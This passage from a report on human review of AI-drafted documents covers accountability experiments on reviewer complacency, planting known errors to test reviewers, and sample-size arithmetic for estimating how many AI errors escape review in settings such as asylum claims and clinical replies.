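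Le and Kunz conclude that weak accountability causes complacency, but their analyses seem to use how accountable people felt instead of which instructions they were randomly assigned. Conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more carefully, whatever their instructions. Apart from its link with complacency, feeling accountable was not significantly related to accepting the faulty posts. The results are therefore only suggestive evidence that managers can get people to catch more errors by making them accountable.

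In one of the later experiments, the AI's refund report didn't mention a missing charger, and in another, its schedule left out a break that a doctor had requested. The main results concern how willing people were to check AI output, and don't establish how accountability affects the share of omissions they catch. In the refund experiment, the link between weak accountability and complacency was strongest when people had a complicated task and a heavy workload, as they do in many offices that adopt these tools.

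The final experiment compared two kinds of accountability. Participants reviewed an AI letter that blamed a customer's power supply for a fault that might have come from the television itself. Complacent people were more inclined to accept faulty output when the company judged staff on whether they followed its procedures, but this link was not significant when it judged them on results. Le and Kunz suggest that people can mistake completing the required steps for a real check.

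Employers can't easily judge reviewers on results when errors are rarely discovered. If a summary omits an arrest and the official refuses the claim, the mistake may surface months later on appeal, or never. An employer who wants to reward careful checking needs a way to find errors sooner.

### Planted errors

A supervisor can test a reviewer by adding a known error to a draft, checking whether the reviewer corrects it, and removing it before anyone acts on the text. Biro and colleagues used this method to test doctors' replies to patients. It measures the share of errors that reviewers miss, which is one of the two quantities in the escaped-error formula.

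To test reviewers with planted errors, someone has to write believable ones and make sure that none reaches a patient or claimant. Using closed cases avoids that danger, but reviewers may behave differently if they realise it is a test. The test will also overstate how well they catch errors if the planted ones are more obvious than real ones, or frequent enough to put reviewers on guard.

The planted errors need to vary. In the experiment on wrongly graded student work in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), teachers deferred to AI over harsh grades but not over generous ones. An audit using only generous grades would have missed this deference. Similarly, an employer who plants only false statements will not learn whether reviewers catch omissions.

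### How many cases to check

To estimate how many real errors get through, a checker can take a random sample of finished cases, read each source in full and compare it with the approved text. An employer can't get this estimate from planted errors.

Suppose the checkers find no serious error in *n* cases. If a proportion *p* of all cases contained one, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The employer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any error rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The limit is where:

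*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p*

If checkers read *n* cases and find no serious errors, the true rate of such errors is probably below about 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of 1%, they have to read about 300 cases and find none.

This assumes that they catch every serious error in the cases they read. If they miss half, an error rate of 1% will produce a visible error in only 0.5% of the sample, so they need about 600 cases. In general:

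*cases needed ≈ 3 / (rate to rule out × share of errors the checkers find)*

| Rate to rule out | Checkers find every error | Checkers find half | Checkers find one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 120 | 300 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 15,000 |

An employer can plant errors to estimate the share that checkers find. If the checkers find 20 out of 40 planted errors, the best estimate is half, but the true share could plausibly be between 35% and 65%. The employer would then need between 460 and 850 cases to rule out a 1% rate.

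If the checkers find even one serious error in 300 cases, and miss none, the employer can rule out only serious-error rates above about 1.6%. The estimate applies only to the AI system and the kind of cases sampled, so a software update or a new group of claimants is a reason to sample again.

At 72 minutes per transcript, reading 300 transcripts would take 360 hours, or nearly ten weeks of full-time work for one person. A department that decides tens of thousands of claims has the staff for that, but a small clinic does not.

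Sampling also works badly for rare errors. In the X-ray study, 0.1% of cases had a confirmed missed finding. At that rate, a sample of 300 cases would contain no errors about three times out of four. An AI second reader can check every case, so it is better suited to finding rare errors, if it can recognise them.

Neither sampling nor planted errors measures what the reviewer understands. A supervisor could measure this with little effort by closing the file and the draft after some of the sampled cases and asking the reviewer a few questions, including one about something the draft left out.

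### Regular work without AI

The World Economic Forum proposes that people who work with AI should regularly practise without it, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. It wants institutions to require this practice rather than leave it to individuals.

It is unclear how much practice people need. The experienced Norwegian colonoscopy doctors showed no clear decline after using AI, so they may not have needed any. The case for practice is stronger for trainees, because the developers learned much less about a new programming library when they had AI.

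If an official worked without the summary tool on one case in ten, the average time saved in the Home Office pilot would fall only slightly, from 23 minutes per case to about 21. After writing her own summary, she could compare it with the AI's, which would give her feedback and her employer a check on the tool. If the employer chose those cases at random, it could also estimate how often the AI's drafts contain errors before review.

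### Whether reading the source defeats the purpose

The obvious objection to several of these procedures is that they remove the reason for using AI. If the official reads the whole transcript before she sees a summary, the summary saves her no reading, and an employer who bought the tool to get through more cases doesn't get that benefit.

One reply is that reviewers can concentrate their reading where errors are serious or hard to see, which fits Article 14's requirement that oversight match the risk. A doctor might glance at a draft that confirms an appointment, but read the patient's message and record in full before answering a question about new symptoms. Researchers might check a trial's number of participants against one highlighted passage, but read the whole article before judging its risk of bias. If an office required reviewers to read the full source first in a quarter of its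 cases, it could keep roughly three-quarters of the time that drafts save.

Choosing those cases before anyone has read them is difficult. An AI's confidence is a poor guide, since in one set of experiments a model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The employer could use features visible from the start, such as a long transcript or a child patient. But some dangerous cases look routine, as when a child's diabetic ketoacidosis resembles a stomach bug, so the employer would also need to check a random sample of the supposedly easy cases to find out whether the sorting works.

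This reply doesn't work when a serious error is possible in nearly every case. A wrongly refused asylum claim can send someone back to persecution, and British officials have to read all the evidence in every claim. AI can still help them find passages, refresh their memory and write up decisions. But if managers set targets assuming officials will spend a third less time on each transcript, officials who need longer to read it properly will have to miss their targets or read less.
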